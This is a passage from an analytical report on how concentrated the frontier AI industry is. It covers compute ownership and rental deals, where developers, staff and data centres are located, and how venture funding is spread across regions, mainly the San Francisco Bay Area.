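| Six months | 12 | 51% | about 580 |

The share in the last row is probably too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta. But the contribution of the five is far from 1,800 in all of these totals.

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than its use, because renting gives access to customers who don't own chips, though only if they can pay. Google owns 25% of the world's compute, and the other four hyperscalers together own 46%. If those four held equal shares of 11.5%, the five companies would contribute 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that sums squared shares. An unequal split would make their contribution higher.

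### Renting from a rival

While a rental contract runs, the customer normally decides what the chips do. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute during one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic chose this allocation, although other companies owned nearly all of the hardware.

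Models that a cloud company hosts on its own service are an exception. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI may be unable to switch the chips that run them to research. Epoch AI therefore leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to about 25%. Epoch AI does include the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. They make up roughly 10% of it.

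The contract determines who controls rented chips in later years. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had asked for a short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

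By November, Anthropic had two agreements to buy computing power from SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or about $37 billion a year. SpaceX can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX, a competitor, will therefore be able to withdraw, within a few months, capacity that costs almost as much as all the compute and infrastructure Anthropic was recently buying.

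Google also rents computing power from SpaceX, a competitor, even though it owns the world's largest fleet of AI chips. Under a deal starting in October 2026, it pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, equivalent to about 280,000 Nvidia H100s. Google is also one of the main suppliers of computing power to Anthropic, another competitor.

These deals change who uses compute without changing who owns it. If Anthropic had already been renting Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, with everything else the same, it would have used 1.47 million H100e and SpaceXAI about 0.34 million. The HHI among the five developers would have been about 2,350 instead of 2,220.

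Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its other suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Long contracts probably reduce the risk of losing capacity, but they also bind the customer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes minimum payments even if it leaves reserved capacity idle: Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion.

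Anthropic is trying to depend less on these companies. It plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of chip capacity from AMD, a competitor of Nvidia (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). It is also leasing data centres that partners will set up and manage for it. For now it still rents far more than it owns. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

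### Whether two developers could take most of the compute

A developer that rents can increase its share of the world's compute as fast as it can sign contracts. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI and Anthropic might together use most of the total within a few years. OpenAI's compute had roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock had tripled in 2025. Suppose that the two developers start with 20% of the total and continue to quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

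share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

At these growth rates, the two developers' share of the compute would double in about two and a half years, pass 80% in five, and pass 100% during the sixth, so the two rates cannot both last. Epoch AI uses this to illustrate a limit: once the two developers use most of the compute, they can grow only as fast as the total does. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

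Later data suggest that the difference in growth rates is larger than Epoch AI assumed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li reports that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, less than the assumed threefold. Chip sales are consistent with this. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

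Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so three times the spending could buy nearly four times the compute. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, which may have temporarily cancelled out that gain. If the two developers quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, their combined share of that stock would double in 1.6 years and reach 80% in just over three years.

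Funding has been available so far. The two companies' combined revenue rose from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

The developers' plans for electrical power imply a lower path. Anthropic expects 5 gigawatts in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts for OpenAI at the end of 2026, and says OpenAI's own forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 could mean 12. OpenAI's past figures imply that computing power per watt grows by about a third each year. Combining these numbers with 2.6-fold growth in the world's stock of computing power gives a rough projection.

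| End of year | Anthropic (GW) | OpenAI (GW) | Combined share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 2026 | 5 | 5.5 | about 30% |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 12 | about 31% |

The two developers' share of the world's compute rises in 2026 at least as fast as in Epoch AI's illustration, then almost stops rising. It would keep rising if the world's compute grew more slowly. If that total only doubled in 2027, for example, the same plans would give the two developers about 41% of it. Hyperscalers' capital spending showed no sign of such a slowdown in early 2026. Bogaart and colleagues found that spending was on trend, and project $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

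Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects a majority much sooner. He says OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an item on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He forecasts that the world will add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and that the two developers will be taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. Half of the 2027 additions would be 25 gigawatts, but the plans in the table add only about 11. Plans can grow quickly, though. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $45 billion in May 2026 and up to $120.5 billion by October.

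## Where the companies, their staff and their data centres are

Nearly all the American frontier developers have their head offices in the Bay Area, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic are within a few miles of each other in San Francisco. About half of Anthropic's staff are based in the Bay Area. The largest data centres that serve OpenAI and Anthropic are in Texas and Indiana.

### Head offices

OpenAI's main offices are in Mission Bay, a redeveloped district south of downtown San Francisco. Anthropic works from 500 Howard Street, downtown, and plans to move to a tower at 300 Howard Street in 2027, according to the property-data company CoStar. Meta runs its AI laboratory from Menlo Park.

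Securities filings give little information about where AI staff work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, lists its principal executive offices at 548 Market Street, San Francisco. The address includes a private mailbox number, so it identifies the company's home city but not where its staff work. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, publish company-wide headcounts without separate figures for their AI laboratories.

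Several newer laboratories are also in the Bay Area. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, is in San Francisco. Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, splits its staff between Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Other companies that build large models are based elsewhere, including Microsoft and Amazon in the Seattle area and Mistral in Paris.

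The next table groups developers by location at three cutoffs for lag, using the August 2026 data. For now, it lists both Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI under the Bay Area.

| Maximum lag | In the Bay Area | Elsewhere | Bay Area share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | OpenAI, Anthropic | None | 2 of 2 |
| 6 months | The same two | Moonshot (Beijing), Alibaba (Hangzhou) | 2 of 4 |
| 12 months | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines | The same two, plus DeepSeek (Hangzhou), Z.ai (Beijing), MiniMax (Shanghai) | 6 of 11 |

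All the American developers in the table are in the Bay Area, and all the others are Chinese. The Chinese companies are clustered too, with two in Beijing and three in Hangzhou and Shanghai, which are about 100 miles apart.

### Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI

DeepMind began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, an AI team based mainly in California. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, ran the combined laboratory from London, so until the summer of 2026 one could reasonably say it was based there.

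Google changed this in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chair and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over. *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for frontier research, the development of the Gemini models and the Gemini app, and answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a shift of leadership from London to California. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the change followed delays to models and several prominent departures.

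Many of the laboratory's researchers probably still work in London, since having a new chief in California does not require them to move. Decisions about what Google trains and releases are now better attributed to Mountain View, but a government looking for people with the relevant skills could still find them in London.

SpaceXAI is difficult to place for a different reason. Its parent, SpaceX, is headquartered in Starbase, a town in southern Texas that the company created. The AI subsidiary's corporate home is Palo Alto, according to CoStar, and its data centres are around Memphis, Tennessee. CRE Daily's *SpaceX IPO Puts Its US Expansion Real Estate in Focus* reports nearly 200,000 square feet in Palo Alto and nearly 900,000 across the three Memphis data centres. Measured by floor space, the company is mostly in Tennessee, but most of the space there is used for machines.

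Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI should be classified by the same rule. If a laboratory is based where its parent company is, Google DeepMind is in the Bay Area and SpaceXAI is in Texas. If it is based where its own leadership is, SpaceXAI is in Palo Alto, and DeepMind moved from London to California in August 2026. Only the second rule puts all five large US developers in the Bay Area, and only since that move.

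### Weighting the firms by compute

OpenAI used nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but a list of addresses gives them equal weight. The next table weights each company by its share of the five companies' combined compute, and adds up the shares in order of how firmly each company is based in San Francisco.

| Developer | Head office | Official metropolitan area | Share of the five | Running total |
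|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco | 28.4% | 28% |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco | 19.4% | 48% |
| Meta | Menlo Park | San Francisco | 16.3% | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | Mountain View (formerly London) | San Jose | 25.8% | 90% |
| SpaceXAI | Palo Alto | San Jose | 10.0% | 100% |

Firms based in the city of San Francisco account for about 48% of the total. The official San Francisco metropolitan area has 64%, and the Bay Area as a whole has 90% or 100%, depending on where SpaceXAI is counted. If DeepMind were counted in London and SpaceXAI in Palo Alto, the Bay Area's share would be 74%. Google's reorganisation added about 26 percentage points to the Bay Area's share under the leadership rule, without moving any chips.

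These percentages cover only five American companies. Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100e. Even if frontier developers had used all of it, including it would reduce the Bay Area's share only from 100% to about 86%. This estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

If Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX had begun by the end of 2025, the share of the two San Francisco firms would have been 52% instead of 48%.

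### How much of the clustering could be chance

Any industry with only five firms will look clustered on a map, because all of its activity falls in five places at most. Glenn Ellison and Edward Glaeser, two American economists, published an index in 1997 that corrects for this. It begins with a raw measure of how far an industry's geography departs from that of the economy as a whole:

G = (s₁ − x₁)² + (s₂ − x₂)² + …

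Here s₁ is the first area's share of the industry's jobs and x₁ is its share of all jobs. The second ingredient, H, is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of the industry's plants, based on their shares of its jobs and scaled from 0 to 1. Finally, let X be the sum of the squared shares of all jobs, x₁² + x₂² + …. The Ellison-Glaeser index is then:

γ = [G − (1 − X) × H] ÷ [(1 − X) × (1 − H)]

The economists compared location to throwing darts at a map. Each plant is a dart whose chance of hitting an area equals that area's share of all jobs. If the plants land independently, G will equal (1 − X) × H on average, so the formula subtracts that amount. Random location would produce an index of 0 on average, and an index of 1 means the whole industry is in one place. For American manufacturing, Ellison and Glaeser treated values above 0.05 as high and values below 0.02 as low.

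To apply this to frontier AI, treat each developer as a single plant and use compute in place of jobs, since most of the companies do not publish laboratory staff by site. H is then 0.222, which is the earlier HHI of 2,220 divided by 10,000. One candidate site is London, so the map has to be the whole world, where no single city has more than a tiny share of all jobs. The x terms nearly vanish and the formula reduces to:

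γ ≈ (G − H) ÷ (1 − H)

| How the five are placed | G | γ |
|---|---|---|
| All in the Bay Area, as one place | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepMind in London, the rest in the Bay Area | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Official San Francisco and San Jose areas as two places | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| DeepMind in London, SpaceXAI in Texas | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| San Francisco, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto as four places | 0.33 | 0.14 |
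| Five different cities, far apart | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the effect of the correction. Five companies with no neighbours still have a raw score of 0.22, while a thousand equal-sized plants scattered at random would score about 0.001. Anyone comparing the raw scores would conclude that the five companies were very strongly clustered, when their score is higher only because the industry is divided among fewer sites.

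The correction works only on average, and with five firms a single coincidence can still raise the index a lot. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind happened to share a city and the other three companies were scattered, γ would be 0.19, nearly four times the threshold for high concentration. If five firms each picked an American metropolitan area at random, in proportion to jobs, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least two picked the same one.

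The Bay Area has about 2% of American jobs, so if five companies were located independently and at random in proportion to jobs, the probability that all five would be there is a few in a billion. This rules out random scatter but does not explain why the companies are clustered. Their locations were not independent, because former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic and started it nearby. The index also cannot distinguish between firms attracting one another and some advantage of the place itself.

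The choice of boundary matters about as much as the choice of companies. Treating the Bay Area's towns as separate places cuts the index from 1.00 to 0.14. An index of 0.14 would still count as high in manufacturing, but it depends entirely on OpenAI and Anthropic being in the same city.

### The wider AI workforce

The Bay Area had 13% of AI-related job postings in the United States, according to Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025). That is about six times its share of American jobs, but 87% of the postings were elsewhere.

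Brookings compared 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and the adoption of AI by businesses. Only San Francisco and San Jose qualified as "Superstars", with unmatched strength in all three. Another 28 were strong in all three but to a lesser degree, and the remaining 165 had larger gaps. Brookings says AI activity is spreading, but only modestly beyond the main centres.

An earlier map of AI talent by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, put 27% of the country's AI workforce in San Francisco, 13% in New York and 9% in Seattle. San Francisco had the slowest growth of any hub, at 18%, compared with 30% to 57% in East Coast hubs. San Francisco's 27% share can't be compared with its 13% share in the later study, because CSET counted people in jobs and the later study counted advertisements. The growth rates are better evidence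 that the wider workforce was spreading, since CSET calculated them all the same way.

GlobeSt (2025) reports a third measure, an analysis by the property-software company VTS of the main places where companies hire AI talent. San Francisco had 34%, New York 24%, and Silicon Valley and Seattle 8% each. The Bay Area's combined 42% is more than three times the share that Brookings found, probably because job postings include those from every bank and hospital looking for someone with AI skills, while VTS follows a narrower group of employers.

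### Frontier researchers

The people who design and train frontier models are a much smaller group, probably a few thousand worldwide, and nobody seems to have published a count of them by city. Their locations can't be inferred from the workforce figures, which count an Ohio insurer's posting for a machine-learning engineer the same as an OpenAI posting for a researcher. The Bay Area's 13% share might fall very little even if every frontier researcher left the region.

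In January 2026 Anthropic, one of the two most San Francisco-based developers, had 2,500 employees worldwide, of whom 1,300 (52%) worked in the San Francisco area, according to SFist (2026). These figures include sales staff and lawyers as well as researchers. Researchers may well be more concentrated than their colleagues, since a company needs salespeople near customers and can keep a research team together, but both OpenAI and Anthropic also do research in London and Zurich. Anthropic has also grown quickly since January 2026, so the share may have changed.

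The compute table counts each developer entirely at the location of its head office. If only about half of each company's staff were in the Bay Area, weighting by staff would put the region's share of the industry nearer to half than to all of it. The figure of one half is a guess based on one company's figures, and the true share could differ a good deal among the five.

### Office space

Leases give more recent evidence than workforce studies. In 2023 OpenAI leased more than 480,000 square feet in San Francisco and Anthropic about 230,000, according to Fortune (2024). In January 2026 Anthropic leased all 420,000 square feet of 300 Howard Street for 13 years. CoStar reports that it later converted its 240,000-square-foot sublease at 500 Howard into a direct lease, took three floors at 400 Howard and rented space for another 350 desks at 405 Howard to use until the move. Given the 13-year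 lease, Anthropic presumably expects to keep a large part of its staff in the city.

AI companies have accounted for 30% of San Francisco office leasing since 2023, and the city's office vacancy rate fell from 34.7% to 29.7% in the year to mid-2026, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco’s Office Market* (2026) reports that AI firms occupied a tenth of the city's office market by August. Leasing was on pace to reach 15.3 million square feet for the year, comparable to the 1996 peak, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026).

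VTS also tracks the space that companies are looking for but have not yet leased. Moreira's *AI Office Demand Report* counts 453 such searches by AI companies in 17 American markets, totalling 16.8 million square feet. The Bay Area accounts for about 46% of this, with 5.0 million square feet in San Francisco and 2.8 million in Silicon Valley, while New York has 2.7 million. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) notes that VTS sells software to landlords, who gain from news of strong demand, but that its platform handles more than 60% of the country's top-grade office space.

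The most quoted finding is that one San Francisco district, which includes Howard Street and Mission Bay, has 25% of the national demand, which would be 4.2 million square feet. But Moreira gives 2.69 million for the neighbouring South Financial District, and together the two districts would have about 6.9 million, more than the 5.0 million for the entire city. The district and city figures therefore cannot be on the same basis, and the city's share seems safer to use.

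Moreira finds that tenant demand in San Francisco comes mainly from laboratories that build general-purpose models, while demand in New York comes from companies that build products on top of those models. In Silicon Valley, nearly all of the demand is in San Jose, from companies that design chips and other AI hardware, and Moreira calls San Jose "its own cluster, not an extension of SF". This is a fair objection to treating the Bay Area as one place. But Neely (2026) reports, in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*, that OpenAI was among the companies signing major leases in Silicon Valley in 2026. In earlier booms, companies such as Google started in Silicon Valley and later opened offices in San Francisco. Frontier developers are now expanding in the opposite direction, and if that continues, the two halves of the region will be harder to tell apart.

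Office space is a loose guide to staff numbers. The property firm CBRE expects the Bay Area to add more than 50,000 AI workers by 2030, and AI companies' offices there to grow from 5 million to 21 million square feet, according to Malone Méndez (2026). The extra space would give each new worker up to 320 square feet. Anthropic's headquarters had about 185 square feet per local employee in January 2026, not counting its other offices. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless companies lease well ahead of hiring, as some tenants in New York already do. Leases therefore reflect what companies and their investors expect, and a fall in funding could leave much of the space empty.

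### Data centres

The largest AI data centres are all far from California. The next table lists the five with the most compute in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's survey, which is based on satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Data centre | Place | Owner | Compute (thousand H100e) | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112 | 946 |
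| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019 | 824 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818 | 1,037 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769 | 636 |
| Google Pryor (North) | Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | 637 | under 473 |

Abilene, the closest of these to San Francisco, is about 1,300 miles away. New Carlisle ranks first by power but third by compute, because Amazon's chips do less computing per watt than the newest Nvidia chips. The order by power is uncertain, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a power estimate about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and New Carlisle and Colossus 2 differ by much less than that.

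The data centres are far from the companies mainly because they need so much electricity. Each of the three largest sites has more power capacity for its computing equipment, excluding cooling, than San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. Few places can add that much supply within a year or two. Epoch AI finds that many new sites are near major power infrastructure and fibre networks in the Midwest and South, and CoStar cites the availability of land and power among the reasons for choosing Memphis.

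For a data centre developer, the price of Californian electricity matters less than how soon it is available. A 1,000-megawatt site running at 70% of capacity uses about 6.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a difference of ten cents per kilowatt-hour would come to about $610 million a year. But the chips in such a building cost tens of billions of dollars and lose value every month the connection is delayed.

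Researchers lose little by being so far from the machines. They can start and monitor training runs over the internet, and a signal takes only a few hundredths of a second to cross the country and return. But the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections to one another. This favours very large single sites, wherever there is enough power for them. In August 2024 the largest site was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with computing power equivalent to 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The record has doubled about every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI.

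The sites under construction are also far from the Bay Area. The largest by planned capacity is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028, followed by expansions or new sites in Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee. Bisnow, a property news service, cites estimates by the property firm JLL that North America has more than 35 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction, nearly as much as the 39 gigawatts already in place. Most of the capacity under construction is in areas that had few data centres until recently, with West Texas, Tennessee, Wisconsin and Ohio gaining the most. These totals cover all data centres, not only those for AI.

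The data centres are also much more spread out than the head offices. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centres, which together have 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing. Texas has 14 of them, the most of any state, and Ohio and Virginia have 7 each. The five largest data centres by power have about a quarter of the total capacity, and the fifth largest is in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

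## Where investment in AI companies goes

Venture capital is money that investors put into private companies in exchange for shares. Venture statistics assign each funding round to the city of the company's head office, regardless of where the investors are or where the company spends the money. On that basis, the Bay Area received 60% of the world's investment in private AI companies in 2025. It also received 77% of all US venture capital in the first half of 2026, but about two thirds of that money went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

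### Venture funding by region

AI companies worldwide raised $211 billion in 2025, and Bay Area companies received $126 billion of it, according to HumanX's *AI Investment Doubles to $211B as Bay Area Cements Role* (2026). The source is a press release for a report by HumanX, which runs an AI conference in San Francisco, and the data company Crunchbase. The region had only 22% of the deals, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* (2026), so its rounds were larger on average than those elsewhere. In the Bay Area, 92 companies raised $113 billion in rounds of at least $100 million. Rounds of that size made up 90% of the region's AI funding, compared with about 59% elsewhere.

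Laboratories that build general-purpose models raised $87 billion of the world total. Even if all of them had been in the Bay Area, the region's other AI companies would have received $39 billion of the remaining $124 billion, or 31%. Some of the laboratories are elsewhere, so those other companies' actual share was higher.

Other databases give different totals because they cover different companies. *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone* (Walker, 2026) uses Dealroom data on start-ups of all kinds, and compares the Bay Area's $154 billion with $118 billion for the next ten regions combined. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) puts the Bay Area's share of US funding at only 41.3%, but it covers only start-ups that use the software company Carta. Those in the Bay Area raised about $40 billion, a quarter of Dealroom's total for the region, and the data probably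 miss many of the largest AI rounds.

US venture investment reached $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly 30% more than in all of 2025, according to the second-quarter report from the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). AI companies received 86% of that investment. Bay Area companies in all industries raised $319.7 billion over the same period.

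The totals in these sources imply that the Bay Area received between 74% and 90% of US investment in AI, though none gives the share directly. The low end applies if the region received all of the $56.8 billion that companies outside AI raised nationally, and the high end if it received none. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reports that the consultancy BCG had earlier put the Bay Area's share of North American AI funding at over 70%.

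### The share without OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same quarter and $65 billion in the next. Together that is $217 billion, or 43% of all the money that start-ups anywhere in the world raised in those six months, according to Riley (2026), in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*. Taking the two companies out of both the Bay Area total and the national total gives:

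(319.7 − 217) ÷ (412.7 − 217) = 102.7 ÷ 195.7 ≈ 52%

| Period in 2026 | Bay Area ($ billion) | US ($ billion) | Bay Area share | Share without OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 221.1 | 267.2 | 83% | 60% |
| Second quarter | 98.6 | 145.5 | 68% | 42% |
| First half | 319.7 | 412.7 | 77% | 52% |

Two companies therefore account for about 25 percentage points of the region's share. The remaining 52% is still very high for a region with about a fifth of the country's deals. In the second quarter, Bay Area companies other than Anthropic raised $33.6 billion, nearly three times as much as all of New York's.

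In the first quarter, five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks) raised $195.6 billion, or 73% of the national total (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). All five were in the Bay Area, and without them the region's share for the quarter drops from 83% to 36%. In February alone, three of the five raised 83% of the world's venture funding, according to *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026).

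California had received $366 billion in investment by 20 August, more than three times as much as the other 49 states combined, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California's Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). The article attributes half of the $366 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the rounds it lists for them add up to 59%. Without those rounds, California's share of the national total falls from at least 75% to about 55%.

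The third quarter was a partial test of how much AI's share of venture funding depends on the two companies, because neither closed a giant round. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion that US companies had raised by the end of September. Subtracting the first half leaves about $103 billion for the third quarter. AI companies received about 69% of that, still most of the money but a smaller share than in the first half. The worldwide share for the quarter was similar, at almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

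### Private valuations

Jain's estimate that the Bay Area had 91% of the value of generative AI unicorns at the end of 2025 depends on the same two companies, OpenAI, worth $500 billion, and Anthropic, worth about $350 billion. The 97 companies in the sample made up 22% of the $5.8 trillion value of all unicorns, or about $1.28 trillion. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the Bay Area had roughly $310 billion out of $425 billion, or 73%. By Jain's figures, the two also accounted for 87% of the $778 billion that established generative AI unicorns gained in value during 2025.

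The sample has no public companies. Google and Meta would add to the Bay Area's total, Microsoft and Amazon to Seattle's, and Alibaba to Hangzhou's, but the amounts would depend on how much of each company's value is attributed to AI. Jain also excludes Databricks, because it supports AI but doesn't earn most of its revenue from generative AI, and includes some companies that make chips or run data centres. Elad Gil, who published the analysis, is an investor with a stake in how attractive the sector looks.

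The Bay Area had 39% of the total value of unicorns across all industries, up from 29% a year earlier. Its share was 63% among companies that had become unicorns since the start of 2023 and 33% among the rest. The region's lead is therefore partly a result of AI companies' recent growth.

A private valuation is usually the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares. PitchBook and the NVCA warn that this reflects the highest price in the round, which not every investor pays. Valuations can also change quickly. Anthropic's valuation before new money rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months, and its May round took it to $965 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion. Another region's share of total valuation would have fallen sharply over those months even if its companies had kept their value.

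### Where the money comes from

Conventional venture funds could not have paid for all of this. They collect money from pension funds, university endowments and other institutions, then invest it over several years. US venture funds raised $67 billion in 2025, the least in nine years, while start-ups received $320 billion, according to NVCA (2026). Some of the difference came from money that funds had raised earlier. But OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised more than three times that $67 billion in the first half of 2026.

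Large companies supplied much of the rest. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's round, and Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest $30 billion each. Only Nvidia has its head office in the Bay Area, so companies based elsewhere committed $80 billion of the $110 billion. State-backed investors from the Gulf have also bought shares in frontier developers. MGX of Abu Dhabi has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic.

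In the first quarter of 2026, corporate investors took part in 23% of US venture deals, and those deals made up 89.9% of the money invested. PitchBook-NVCA counts the full value of a round if a corporation contributed any part of it, so the 89.9% includes money from other investors. Private equity firms took part in rounds worth 89.0% of the total, and governments and sovereign wealth funds in rounds worth 27.0%. *资本即产能* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes 87.9% of US venture investment in AI to corporate investors, probably by the same method.

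The Bay Area has a large share of the venture firms that choose where to invest. Its funds attracted half of all commitments to US venture funds over the past decade, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), though the institutions that made those commitments can be anywhere. New and small firms seem to be moving away from the region, or at least having more success outside it. In 2026, emerging managers closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years, according to Robbins's *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (2026).

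Much of the money also soon leaves the region, because a developer's largest expense is compute and the largest data centres are in other states. Venture statistics record Amazon's investment in Anthropic as investment in San Francisco, even though the money comes from a Seattle company and Anthropic uses it to rent Amazon's data centre campus in Indiana.

### Investments that return to the investor

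Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, so some of the money it invests can come back as payment for cloud services. Money that Nvidia invests can also come back when the developer, or a cloud company that serves it, buys Nvidia's chips. Huxiu reports that Nvidia made more than $40 billion of equity investments in AI in the first four months of 2026, and that cloud companies use investments to secure long contracts.

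A cloud company might buy $10 billion of shares in a developer that agrees to spend the same amount on the company's cloud services over five years. Venture statistics would then show $10 billion of funding, and the cloud company would eventually report $10 billion of sales. If providing the services cost $6 billion, the company would in effect have paid $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. It could therefore afford to accept a higher valuation than an investor that sells nothing to the developer.

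Critics object that such deals make demand look stronger than it is, since the supplier is financing its own customer. The deals also concentrate risk, because if the developer fails, the supplier loses both the value of its shares and a major customer. But the developer gets computing power it can use to serve its own customers, and if those customers pay enough, the arrangement resembles an ordinary supplier's loan.

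Anthropic has promised at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all of which have invested in it. That is more than twice the $124.3 billion it had raised from all investors by the middle of 2026, so most of the payments will have to come from customers' spending, debt or new share sales. The cloud companies' future sales to Anthropic therefore depend much more on whether its revenue keeps growing than on the money they have already invested.

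Circular investment explains little of the Bay Area's share of venture funding. Leaving out the $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia in OpenAI's round lowers the region's share for the first half of 2026 only from 77% to 72%. Double counting also has little effect. Investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round before it was announced, according to PitchBook-NVCA, but subtracting it changes the region's share by less than one percentage point.

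In the same report, Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan compares the largest investments in frontier AI to private infrastructure finance, with very large payments, long durations and an emphasis on access to compute. This describes the biggest rounds better than the usual picture of venture capital, in which a fund backs dozens of small companies and expects most to fail. Comparing these rounds with venture funding in earlier booms can therefore exaggerate how unusual they are. Railways and telephone networks also needed large sums, but their owners would have raised much of the money by selling bonds and publicly traded shares.

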